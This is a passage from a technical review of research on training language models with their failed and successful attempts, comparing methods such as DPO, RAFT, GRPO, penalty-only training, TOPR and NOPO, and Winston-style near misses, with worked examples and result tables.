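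The form measured against the base model avoids this failure because its target ratio is 2.7 times the one the model started with. Sarangi and Sinha prove that it never does worse than the base model, whatever the margin, the weight or the number of decisions. This holds because it never multiplies a better action's probability by a smaller factor than a worse action's. It can still do worse than success-only training, which multiplies the ratio between the two replies by 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the margin is below log 4, about 1.39, the target increase is smaller than that, and the contrast can't match success-only training for any λ.

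Plain DPO has no margin, and its exact solution on pairs of successes and failures is proportional to π₀(y) · (Q/(1 − Q))^(1/β). In the three-reply example, this gives an average of 72% with β = 1 but only 47% with β = 10, which is worse than success-only training. With β = 0.1, a common setting, it would put almost all the probability on C. Plain DPO did much worse than this in the mathematics experiments, which suggests that real training can end far from the exact solution.

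Which form of the combined loss does better depends on the base model's existing preferences. If the base model gives better replies at least as much probability as worse ones, the form measured against it does at least as well as the plain form, as in the table. If it gives better replies less probability than worse ones, the plain form does at least as well. For example, suppose the base model wrote the better reply only 10% of the time. With a margin of 1, the plain form would raise this to 73.1%, for an average success rate of 63.9%. The form measured against the base model would raise it to only 23.2%, for an average success rate of 33.9%. If the base model ranks some replies correctly and others wrongly, neither form is guaranteed in general to do better.

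### A counterexample with several decisions

The guarantee of beating success-only training doesn't extend to tasks with several decisions in a row. Sarangi and Sinha construct a task in which success-only training beats both forms at every margin and every finite weight. With one choice of its parameter, it looks like this:

| Situation | First option | Second option | Base probability of the first option |
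|---|---|---|---|
| Start 1 (87% of attempts) | Succeeds 90% of the time | Leads to the follow-up | 50% |
| Start 2 (13% of attempts) | Succeeds 70% of the time | Succeeds 5% of the time | 50% |
| Follow-up | Always succeeds | Always fails | 10% |

Success-only training easily teaches the model to always take the right option at the follow-up. Moving there then becomes the best choice at Start 1, with a success rate of 100% instead of 90%. Before this training, the move looks like a serious mistake, because the base model succeeds at the follow-up only 10% of the time.

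The data for Start 1 still reflect the base model's old weakness. Success-only training cuts the probability of moving to the follow-up from 50% to 10%, which is already too large a drop. Contrast with failures, using a large margin and a weight of 20, cuts it to 6%, because the old failures count against that move a second time.

Using a small margin to soften the push doesn't help, because at Start 2 the second option really is bad, and a softer push leaves the model choosing it more often. Sarangi and Sinha set the frequencies of the two starts so that any gain at one is smaller than the loss at the other.

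However, the difference is only 0.04 percentage points. The base model succeeds 48.3% of the time, success-only training raises this to 87.62%, and the contrast with a weight of 20 raises it to 87.58%. The example rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show that contrast is likely to do much harm.

Recorded failures can mislead a model that has improved since they were recorded. In the bridge example, a fall recorded before the robot learned to recover makes drifting toward the edge look worse than it now is. New attempts would correct this estimate. Brun and Sun prove that repeated training on successes alone reaches the best policy, and their proof covers tasks with many decisions.

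A language model's whole response can count as a single decision, so the theorem for single decisions applies to ordinary chat. It doesn't cover an agent that acts, observes the result and acts again.

### A test on passage retrieval

Sarangi and Sinha tested the theory on MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and 8.84 million text passages. They used *generative retrieval*, in which a language model reads a query and writes short texts, called identifiers, that point to relevant passages. A separate model scored the passages, and each identifier's reward was the average score of the passages it pointed to. This setup suits the theory well because each identifier is a single decision with a reward between 0 and 1, and both the successes and the failures come from the base model.

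They started from three checkpoints of the same model, saved early, midway and at the end of its ordinary training. For each form of the loss, they tried nine weights and five margins, from 0.1 to 10, and picked the best setting on validation data. The first two columns below show the average reward of identifiers sampled from the model. The last two show the average reward of the list found by a search for the model's most probable identifiers, which matters more in practice.

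| Training | Sampled, early | Sampled, final | Search list, early | Search list, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.530 | 0.631 | 0.394 | 0.474 |
| Successes only | 0.647 | 0.695 | 0.386 | 0.454 |
| Plain contrast plus successes | 0.683 | 0.720 | 0.465 | 0.507 |
| Contrast relative to base plus successes | 0.684 | 0.723 | 0.470 | 0.515 |

Success-only training accounts for most of the gain in sampled reward, and contrast adds another 0.03 to 0.04. However, success-only training made the search lists slightly worse, while both contrastive forms made them clearly better. The standard errors over three runs are about 0.001, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance, although the contrastive losses benefited from a search over 45 settings.

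As the theory predicts, larger margins gave higher sampled rewards. DPO combined with success-only training, which uses no margin, scored 0.527 from the early checkpoint, slightly below the score without any training. Sarangi and Sinha prove that, for two replies, extra weight on successes can't make up for a margin that is too small. The low score is consistent with that result, but poor tuning could also explain it.

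There was weaker support for the prediction that the form measured against the base model gains an advantage as the base model's preferences improve. Its lead in sampled reward showed no clear trend, at 0.001 at the early checkpoint, 0.004 at the midpoint and 0.002 at the end.

Higher reward also didn't always mean better retrieval. Small margins with little weight on successes gave low rewards but good recall, the share of relevant passages found. Sarangi and Sinha prove separate results for rankings, which depend only on the order of the replies, not their probabilities.

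### Limited data and outside demonstrations

All of these proofs concern exact solutions. With limited data, a good reply may never be sampled. A developer who samples eight attempts from the three-reply model has a 43% chance of never seeing C, and then neither method has direct evidence for it.

Russo bounds the difference in success rate between a trained model and the perfect success-conditioned one. For text generation, the difference is at most √(Δ/2), where Δ is the extra loss per response on the successful examples. Even with Δ = 0.02, which is small for a long response, the trained model's success rate could be 10 percentage points lower.

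A real network also can't adjust each reply separately, because the same parameters produce all of them. This can matter a lot, as in Razin and colleagues' experiments, where pushing down one answer made its opposite more likely. Sarangi and Sinha leave limited data and shared parameters to future work.

Most importantly for comparisons with demonstrations, the theory assumes that the successes come from the base model itself. A person or a stronger model may write replies that the base model would almost never produce. If a demonstrator gave reply C 95% of the time and B the rest, perfect cloning would reach an average success rate of 88.5% in one round, compared with 54% from training on the model's own successes and 70.4% with its failures added. If the demonstrator preferred A, cloning would do worse than either. The theorems compare two uses of a model's own attempts, so they don't show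 whether training on those attempts works better than training on someone else's demonstrations.

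## Training on failures alone and on successes alone

The studies discussed so far compared training on successes with training on both successes and failures. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a language model only on its failures. On mathematics problems, this worked about as well as training on both. Other studies found that successes alone are nearly enough, or that leaving out failures makes results much worse. The number of attempts the model gets at each problem explains part of this disagreement.

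### Splitting the reward

In reinforcement learning with a verifier, each attempt typically earns +1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. Zhu and colleagues trained one copy of a model only on its right answers ("reward alone") and another only on its wrong ones ("penalty alone"). They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, the 7,500 training problems of MATH, and eight fresh attempts per problem in each round. They compared the results with those of PPO and GRPO, which use both right and wrong answers.

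Their measure is *Pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Pass@1 is ordinary first-try accuracy, while Pass@256 shows whether the model can solve a problem at all. Estimating this from only k attempts would be noisy. They therefore sampled n attempts, counted the c right ones, and calculated the chance that a random k of them would include a right one:

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

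Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the result is averaged over problems. If 2 of 8 attempts are right, Pass@1 is 25% and Pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test set and on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems:

| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 4 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME, k = 1 | AIME, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
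| None | 63.2% | 83.7% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Reward alone | 74.1% | 81.6% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Penalty alone | 75.7% | 86.9% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 86.7% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 85.6% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |

On MATH, training with the penalty alone came within a point of PPO and GRPO in first-try accuracy and slightly outperformed both with four or more attempts. Training with the reward alone raised first-try accuracy by 11 points, but with four attempts the model already did worse than before training. The AIME results show the same pattern, though the gaps with 256 attempts are at most three problems.

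The difference between penalty alone and reward alone was larger for Qwen3-4B, a model with a "thinking mode" that makes it reason at length before answering. Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode switched off. Penalty alone raised its first-try accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reaches with thinking switched on. GRPO raised it to 93.9%, and reward alone didn't improve the model.

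The comparison is slightly uneven because the PPO and GRPO runs included a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, while the other two did not.

### What each update does to one token

A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Zhu and colleagues work out how one update changes those scores. If the sampled token has probability p, its score rises after a reward or falls after a penalty by an amount proportional to p(1 − p). The score of every other token moves in the opposite direction by an amount proportional to pq, where q is that token's probability.

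Suppose two of four possible tokens lead to a right answer. With invented probabilities and a step size of 1:

| Next token | Before | After rewarding A | After penalizing C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 30% | 37% | 36% |
| B (also right) | 20% | 19% | 23% |
| C (wrong) | 45% | 39% | 36% |
| D (wrong) | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Both updates make a right answer more likely, but the reward lowers the probability of B, which is just as good as A, while the penalty raises it. Once the model solves a problem every time, there are no wrong answers left to penalize, but the reward keeps raising the probability of whichever right solution the model happens to produce. Zhu and colleagues found that the model's entropy dropped quickly under reward alone and stayed close to its original level under penalty alone.

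It is surprising that training on failures alone and training on successes alone give different results, because raising the chance of a right answer and lowering the chance of a wrong one are the same goal. With unlimited fresh samples, the average updates would be identical, much as in Russo's result about success-only training. The difference must come from the limits of real training, such as having only eight attempts per problem and making several updates on each batch. Under reward alone, an answer that happens to come up first and earn a reward then comes up more often and earns more rewards.

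The penalty lowers the probability of a wrong token without identifying the right one. Most of the freed probability goes to the other tokens the model already favors, so the penalty works only if the model's next preferences are good. Suppose the wrong token C has 60%, another wrong token D has 35%, and the right one has 5%. Penalizing C raises D to 45% and the right token to only 5.4%. D will be penalized in turn when the model produces it, but a real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, and a right token that the model almost never writes gains practically nothing.

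Penalizing failures alone mostly brings out what a model can already do. The Qwen3-4B result fits this, since that model could already solve the problems in its other mode. Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models, which are known for strong mathematical reasoning. Venkatkrishna and colleagues warn that certain models improve even when the rewards are random, so a random-reward run would have been a useful control.

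Performance also declined noticeably after hundreds of updates with the penalty alone. Keeping the reward at a tenth of its usual weight prevented the decline. On MATH, that mixture matched PPO's 76.6% on the first try and still scored 96.7% at k = 256, so combining the two signals is probably better than using either alone.

### Successes alone, measured on the first try

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) concluded in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* that failures matter much less. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, along with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, on problems from a collection of about 860,000, with four attempts per problem. Their basic method, RAFT, trains only on successes, in repeated rounds. An improved version, RAFT++, adds two techniques from PPO for reusing a batch. It weights each token by how much its probability has changed since sampling, and it stops increasing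 that probability once it has risen by a set fraction.

| Training | Uses failures | Qwen, 7B | Llama, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| REINFORCE, only problems with mixed results | Yes | 56.4% | 28.5% |

With RAFT++, success-only training trailed GRPO by less than a point on both models in first-try accuracy, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues also found only a small gap in first-try accuracy (74.1% against 76.3% on MATH). The damage they found appears when the model gets several attempts. Xiong and colleagues did not report results for several attempts, but they did see the same warning sign. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, then its entropy fell, its progress slowed after about 100 rounds, and GRPO overtook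 it.

They also found that training on some failures hurts performance. Plain REINFORCE, with rewards of +1 and −1, did worse than RAFT++ on both models. On the Llama model, dropping every problem on which all the attempts were wrong helped more than any other change. GRPO does this automatically, because when all rewards in a group are equal, each one equals the average and every advantage is zero. Xiong and colleagues attribute most of GRPO's lead over REINFORCE to this side effect.

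The one-token arithmetic suggests why. If none of the samples is right, the model may have no likely alternative that is correct, and the penalty just moves it to a different mistake. This happens often with weak models. A model with a 13% chance of solving each problem will fail all four attempts on about 57% of them. Zhu and colleagues' penalty-alone runs included such problems and still did well, perhaps because their models started out much stronger than the Llama model.

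### Code verifiers

*Aletheia* is the clearest evidence on the other side. Models trained to pick the one correct program from a short list lost about 12.6 points at every size when Venkatkrishna and colleagues removed the failures from training. At 1.5 billion parameters, the model trained only on successes scored 32.3%, barely above the 32.1% from random guessing. At the larger sizes, the reward leveled off during training and even fell. Taking a vote over eight answers from each success-only model did not make up for the missing failures.

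The task may explain much of this. With two to five candidates, a guess is right about a third of the time, so many "successes" contain worthless reasoning. A model that works out the answer on 20% of its attempts and guesses on the rest would succeed 46% of the time, and more than half of its successes would be lucky guesses. Success-only training teaches the model to imitate all of these guesses. GRPO also rewards them, but it penalizes unlucky guesses about twice as often. In mathematics, where a guess is almost never right, a success is much stronger evidence of sound reasoning. Repeating the experiment with fifty candidates instead of five could test this explanation.

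The success-only baseline may also have been unnecessarily weak. Plain RAFT trailed GRPO by 4 points on Xiong and colleagues' Qwen model, and RAFT++ closed nearly all of that gap. However, Venkatkrishna and colleagues report that other variants of RAFT were unstable too.

The gap nearly disappeared on one test, in which the wrong programs passed 70–90% of their test cases. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 65.2% when trained on successes alone and 66.8% when trained on failures too. The wrong programs in the training lists were cruder and failed at least half of their tests, so the size of the gap may depend on how plausible the wrong programs are. Success-only training also used about a third as much compute per update at that model size, and this saving may matter more than 1.6 points when the wrong programs are nearly correct.

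### A success-only method that beat GRPO

In *Improving Reasoning Ability via Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation under Positive Rollouts*, Xu and Fang (2026) argue against using failures at all. They point out that there are a great many ways to get a problem wrong, so penalizing a handful of samples covers very few of them. And since probabilities add up to 1, making right answers more likely already makes wrong ones less likely.

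The second point doesn't always hold in practice, since Pang and colleagues found that copying correct solutions made wrong ones more likely too.

Still, their method did better than GRPO on all six models they tried, with Pass@8 gains of 0.6 to 3.1 points averaged across five mathematics benchmarks. The most prominent result, 36.7% against 30.0% on AIME 2025 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is a difference of two problems.

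Besides leaving out the failures, the method gives more weight to right answers the model is already confident in, adds a bonus for entropy, and keeps the model's internal representations close to those of a second copy, which is a slowly updated average of the model. These additions seem to explain why the method beats GRPO. On AIME 2025 and a set of olympiad problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 37.3% with the full method and 33.3% with GRPO. The method scored 30.9% without the slow averaging and 31.7% without the representation matching, both below GRPO.

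One experiment put the failures back in, and the score fell to 30.7%. But it reinforced wrong answers along with right ones, so it does not test the effect of penalizing wrong answers.

These results are compatible with Zhu and colleagues' account. If penalties help mainly by stopping the model from settling on a few solutions too early, then another method that keeps the model stable and its solutions varied could partly replace them. None of the four studies trained a model with more than 14 billion parameters, and a stronger model would produce fewer failures to learn from.

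### When the failures are old

In all four studies, the model keeps generating new attempts during training. Developers often can't do that or don't want to pay for it. Even in nominally online training, sampling and updating often run in parallel, so the attempts come from a slightly older version of the model.

Old failures cause a problem that old successes don't. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, consider what happens if training simply applies REINFORCE to a fixed set of attempts with rewards of +1 and −1. It then maximizes

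Σ log π(y) over the successes − Σ log π(y) over the failures

The first sum can never exceed zero, because no probability exceeds 1, but the second part can grow without limit. Cutting a failure's probability from 1% to 0.1% adds 2.3 to the objective, and cutting it to 0.01% adds another 2.3. This doesn't matter with fresh samples, since a failure the model no longer produces also disappears from the data. With a fixed dataset, training keeps lowering the failure's probability, and because the same parameters produce every other response, this eventually damages those responses too.

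In one experiment, Llama 3 8B wrote 16 solutions to each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, then trained on them once. Plain REINFORCE helped at first, but then the model collapsed, and by the end most of its solutions were too degenerate to state an answer.

PPO avoids the collapse by ignoring a failure once its probability has fallen by a set fraction, 20% in this experiment. But most of the data soon has no effect, and PPO made little progress. TOPR, the method Le Roux and colleagues propose, instead multiplies the penalty on each failure by π/μ, capped at 1, where π is the solution's current probability and μ is its probability when the model wrote it. A failure that has become half as likely therefore gets half the penalty. Successes keep their full weight. Le Roux and colleagues prove that this objective has an upper limit, and that any fixed minimum on the penalty's weight would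 remove that limit.

TOPR beat REINFORCE, PPO and DPO on GSM8K. It also did substantially better than the same method trained on successes alone, which was stable but learned less. Failures helped most on problems the model had rarely or never solved.

### How much weight failures should get

Le Roux and colleagues also varied the balance between successes and failures, partly by changing the *baseline*, a number subtracted from every reward. With rewards of +1 and −1, a baseline of 0.6 gives successes a weight of 0.4 and failures a weight of −1.6. A dataset that is half successes then behaves like one with 20% successes. With a baseline of −1, failures have no weight, so the model trains only on successes.

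Accuracy on both GSM8K and MATH was highest when the effective share of successes was about 10–20%, and it dropped markedly above 50%. A related method, used in repeated rounds of training on GSM8K, kept one correct solution out of 64 for each problem and filled the rest of the batch with failures. This gave 79.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for ordinary sampling. The method helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where correct solutions were scarce.

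Arnal and colleagues' AsymRE (2025) instead favors successes by setting the baseline a little below the average reward, as *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes it. Suppose right answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and half the attempts are right. The usual baseline of 0.5 gives right answers a weight of +0.5 and wrong ones −0.5. Lowering it by 0.1 changes the weights to +0.6 and −0.4. Lowering the baseline is the same as adding a small amount of imitation of everything the older model wrote, right or wrong, which keeps the new model from drifting too far from its data. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) adds the intuition that failures sampled from a different policy aren't particularly worth learning from.

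The two recommendations differ because the methods control the penalty on failures differently. TOPR reduces the penalty for each failure the model has already moved away from, so it can include many failures. AsymRE has no such mechanism and has to weaken the penalty on all failures at once. Le Roux and colleagues argue that a lower baseline guarantees stability only when it is low enough to cancel the failures completely.

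The evidence for AsymRE is mixed. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared it with GRPO on older samples. AsymRE had higher average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks (48.4% against 46.4%) but did worse on three of them, all competition problems, including AIME 2025 (14.2% against 18.5%).

Staleness also upsets the balance between successes and failures in GRPO. Advantages sum to zero within each group, so the two affect the update about equally. According to *ASymPO* (2026), this can break down when training runs in parallel with sampling, because the current model may by then give successes and failures very different probabilities. One side then dominates the loss, and training becomes unstable.

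### When the verifier is wrong

Checks on the final answer accept some flawed reasoning, such as the spurious steps described earlier, so the labels treated as correct so far are sometimes wrong. In *ContextRL*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with a model that answers questions about images. About 8.9% of its training responses had the right answer but faulty reasoning, which is roughly 15% of the responses a final-answer check would have accepted. In one case, the model missed one horse in a picture and counted another that wasn't there, so its answer of "four" was still correct.

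Such errors did moderate harm. When Lu and colleagues replaced 30% of the good solutions in a fine-tuning set with flawed ones, accuracy fell from 78.6% to 77.0% on one visual mathematics benchmark and from 63.1% to 61.3% on another. Scores on perception tests changed less.

Verifiers are much less reliable when nobody has a complete answer key. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, compared several cheap ones with the true results, using answers from Qwen3-4B:

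| Task | Verifier | Accepted answers that were wrong | Rejected answers that were wrong | Share of wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | A few public tests | 20.7% | 100% | 91.3% |
| TACO (programming) | A few public tests | 64.5% | 100% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Checks of format and basic rules | 73.0% | 100% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | The model itself, looking for errors | 46.3% | 95.8% | 12.5% |

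A program that fails a valid test is wrong, but one that passes a few tests may fail others, so nearly all labeling errors are wrong programs marked as successes. On TACO, most of the programs used in success-only training would be wrong.

Xu and colleagues therefore train only on rejected answers. Their method, Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO), lowers the probability of those answers and never rewards accepted ones. It includes two safeguards against the problems above.

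The first makes the penalty weaken as an answer becomes less likely. If r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability under a reference model, the penalty's strength is 2r^β/(1 + r^β). This equals 1 when the two probabilities are the same. With β = 1, it falls to 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as likely as under the reference model.

The second scales the penalty by the share of the problem's 16 attempts that the verifier accepted. The penalty is at a quarter of its strength if four were accepted and zero if none were. The accepted answers don't have to be right, since they only indicate that the model has something plausible to move toward. This scaling is a softer version of dropping problems on which every attempt fails, and performance was worse without it.

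NOPO raised average Pass@16 over five benchmarks from 46.9% to 52.9% with Qwen3-4B, while GRPO, trained on the same imperfect labels, reached 48.9%. The advantage depends heavily on the number of attempts, however. These are the results on CodeContests, where weighted REINFORCE is Zhu and colleagues' mixture of full penalties and small rewards:

| Training | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
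| None | 25.0% | 33.5% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 40.7% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| Weighted REINFORCE | 22.4% | 37.0% | 47.6% | 63.6% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 40.6% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

GRPO beats NOPO by 10 points on the first try, even though about a fifth of the answers GRPO initially rewards are wrong. NOPO does better only at larger k. Zhu and colleagues found a similar advantage for penalties at large k with a reliable verifier, so NOPO's gains may come largely from preserving variety and less from ignoring false acceptances. Repeating the runs with complete test suites would help separate these two effects.

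NOPO also needs a verifier that catches failures. On OlympiadBench, where the self-check caught only about a tenth of the wrong answers, GRPO did slightly better than NOPO with the larger model, Qwen3-8B.

A high Pass@512 is also hard to use in this setting, because someone has to find the right program among 512 attempts. A verifier that accepts many wrong programs can only narrow the search.

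## Whether near misses teach more than random errors

The idea that failures close to success teach more than others is older than modern machine learning. Patrick Winston's 1970 MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, described a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from scenes made of toy blocks. The thesis introduced the *near miss*, a wrong example that is almost right.

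### Winston's arch

Minsky and Papert (1971) describe a lesson of four scenes in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*. A program turns each scene into a network of objects and relations, such as "supported by" and "touching".

1. A brick lies across two upright bricks. The teacher calls this an arch, and the program stores its description.
2. The two uprights now touch. The teacher says this is not an arch, so the program adds a rule that the uprights must not touch.
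3. The uprights no longer support the top brick. This is not an arch either, so the program makes the support relation compulsory.
4. A wedge replaces the top brick. The teacher accepts this as an arch, and the program broadens "brick" to "prism", the smallest class it has that contains both shapes.

The second correct example loosened the description, and the two near misses tightened it. A near miss can do this because it differs from an arch in only one important way, so that difference must be the reason it fails. If a scene differed in five ways, any one or more of them could be the reason, which leaves 31 possible explanations.

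The method needed a careful teacher. *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* (2015) notes that the teacher had to label the near misses and know how the program represented the concept. Minsky and Papert write that examples in the wrong order could mislead the program irreparably.

Winston's program also compared two descriptions explicitly and changed only the part that differed. Most ways of training a neural network on failures don't do this, so the advantage of near misses may not carry over to them.

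### A model trained on wrong answers

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, tested near misses on multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned one copy of a language model on questions with right answers and another copy on questions with wrong answers. To answer a new question, they scored each option by

log p₊(answer | question) − log p₋(answer | question)

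where p₊ comes from the first copy and p₋ from the second. They call the combination Likra, for likelihood ratio. One of their questions asks which substance is a compound. With invented numbers, two of the options might score as follows:

| Option | Copy trained on right answers | Copy trained on wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table salt (right) | −1.1 | −1.6 | +0.5 |
| Salt water (wrong) | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

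The first copy alone would choose salt water, but the difference favors table salt.

The main benchmark was ARC-Challenge, which has 6,615 grade-school science questions for training and 1,172 for testing. The task in HellaSwag is to choose the most sensible ending to a short text.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | Right answers only | Both copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ARC | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
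| Llama 3.2 3B, ARC | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |
| Mistral 7B, HellaSwag | 83.2% | 84.7% | 96.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HellaSwag | 73.1% | 72.5% | 90.7% |

Most of the improvement on ARC came suddenly. Increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128, which takes only eight more updates, raised Mistral's accuracy by nearly 15 points. Doubling the number of right answers added less than one point on average. The right answers were hardly necessary, since replacing the copy trained on them with the untrained model gave a similar curve.

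Hamdan and Yuret then varied the wrong answers. Other options from the same question worked best, followed by wrong answers to other ARC questions. Text from an unrelated test, such as "is playing the piano" as an answer to a question about compounds, worked worst, but even it brought accuracy to about 70%, higher than the accuracy from training on right answers alone.

A model seems unlikely to learn about chemistry from text about piano playing. Hamdan and Yuret argue that the model already had the knowledge and that the wrong answers help bring it out. That is plausible, but the scoring rule may also explain part of the result. A language model gives a high probability to common wording as well as to correct content, and subtracting a second model's score removes some of the effect of common wording. A useful control would subtract the untrained model's score for each answer without the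 question. If that also reached 70%, the model would have learned nothing from the unrelated text.

Another possible explanation for the ranking of wrong answers is that training on plausible options written for the same question best matches the test, where the model must reject such options. The second copy may also learn the style of wrong options. This is a particular concern with HellaSwag, because a language model wrote its wrong endings and people wrote the right ones. A copy trained on the wrong endings could do well by recognizing machine-written text.

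The wrong answers also came from the datasets, not from the model's own attempts, and training never pushed their probability down. The second copy learned to imitate them, and only the scoring contrasted the two copies. Hamdan and Yuret acknowledge that such a pair of models is hard to use for writing text. Their results support the claim that near misses help with judging answers, but not the broader claim that they make a model write better ones.

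### Training a model to write plausible mistakes

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, tested the wider claim in mathematics. Ordinary wrong solutions are often easy to recognize as wrong, so they trained a separate model to produce convincing ones, much as Jung and colleagues trained a failure agent. The method has three stages:

1. Train a reward model on pairs of right and wrong solutions, so that it scores how good a solution looks.
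2. Train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and a reversed reward. A wrong answer in the proper format earns 1 point plus bonuses for convincing reasoning. A right answer earns only a small bonus for its reasoning, and a badly formatted response loses a point.
3. Train the target model with DPO, using its own correct solutions as the preferred responses and the convincing wrong ones as the rejected responses.

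In one example, the reward model scored a convincing wrong solution at 3.34, slightly higher than a correct one at 3.21. It scored an ordinary wrong solution at −3.13.

Di and colleagues applied the third stage to three models that had already had reinforcement learning. The table gives the average of seven benchmarks, five of them in mathematics. (The published averages are lower because they divide the sum of the seven scores by eight.)

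| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| Then DPO with ordinary failures | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| Then DPO with convincing failures | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |
| Then supervised training on wrong solutions | 43.3 | 36.4 | 26.8 |

Training on convincing failures produced higher scores than training on ordinary ones for all three models. However, it improved on reinforcement learning alone by only 0.3 to 0.6 points, and the abstract's figure of 2.03% doesn't match these scores. On the larger Qwen model, scores fell on three of the seven benchmarks. Most of the difference between the two kinds of failure arose because training on ordinary failures lowered scores, especially for the smallest model.

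A second experiment skipped the earlier reinforcement learning and varied the reward for the model that writes the failures. The larger Qwen model averaged 40.3 before training and 42.3 after DPO with the full method. Without the reward model's bonus for convincing solutions, it averaged 40.1, so the whole gain depended on that bonus. This is better evidence that plausibility matters than the main comparison is, because the same kind of model wrote the failures each time. But the gain also vanished when Di and colleagues kept the bonus and stopped rounding it to a few fixed levels, so it may not be very robust.

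When the reward no longer required wrong answers, the rejected responses could include correct solutions, and the average fell to 33.5. As with SPIN's false negatives, the harm from penalizing correct solutions far outweighed the benefit of using convincing failures.

A convincing failure isn't necessarily a near miss in Winston's sense. Most errors in the convincing failures were false facts or misused theorems inside a coherent argument, while ordinary failures mostly contained faulty logic. A solution that relies on a false theorem from the start may differ from a correct one at almost every later step.

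### Three ways to build a failed attempt

In September 2026, a study compared failures that differ from correct solutions to different degrees. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, were looking for a way to reuse problems that a model already solves every time. GRPO learns nothing from them, since every advantage is zero. For about 4,300 such problems, Yang and colleagues replaced two of the eight attempts in each group with artificial failures. They built these in three ways:

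- Take a correct solution and swap only the final answer for a wrong one.
- Take the beginning of a solution and have the model continue toward a given wrong answer.
- Ask the model to write a whole incorrect solution.

The scores are averages over eight benchmarks in mathematics, general reasoning and following instructions.

| Training | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 35.8 |
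| GRPO without artificial failures | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Swapped final answer | 27.7 | 33.4 |
| Continuation toward a wrong answer | 30.3 | 37.3 |
| Whole incorrect solution | 31.5 | 41.2 |

The swapped answer is the closest to a correct solution, differing only at the end, and it gave the worst results. It left the larger model worse than before training. That model scored 4.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 27.4% for GRPO without artificial failures.

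The way GRPO assigns credit probably explains this. In a group of six correct attempts and two failures, each correct attempt has an advantage of about +0.54 and each failure about −1.62. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so in a failure with a swapped answer, nearly all of the penalty falls on sound reasoning. The cancellation that Cheng and colleagues describe helps only with steps that also appear in the correct attempts.

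DPO would treat the same example differently. If the preferred and rejected solutions are identical up to the final answer, their shared tokens contribute equally to the two log ratios and cancel, so only the answer would affect the loss. DPO would not penalize the correct reasoning, but the model would learn little, since it would almost never write a wrong answer straight after a correct derivation. A useful near miss therefore has to contain a mistake the model might make, and the training method has to direct the penalty at that mistake. Setlur and colleagues tried to meet both requirements with per-step DPO.

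Yang and colleagues conclude that a failure should be coherent, with reasoning that leads to its wrong answer. The comparison supports this, but all the failures were staged, like the thrown cans in Mandlekar and colleagues' experiment. They may differ from the model's genuine mistakes. Sampling until the model failed by accident would provide genuine mistakes for comparison, but it could take many attempts on problems this easy.

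Another control suggests that the text of the failures mattered less for the smaller model. Yang and colleagues added three imaginary rewards of zero to each group when calculating the advantages, but included no failed text. This gave every correct attempt an above-average reward. The smaller model's score rose to 30.7, a gain about two-thirds as large as the one from whole incorrect solutions. The larger model's score fell to 35.9, so the failed text did seem to matter for that model.

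The training problems were all mathematical, but most of the larger model's gain over plain GRPO came from other subjects. Its scores on the four mathematics benchmarks changed by less than two points each. Nearly half of the gain came from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, where plain GRPO scored well below the untrained model.

### Copying wrong solutions

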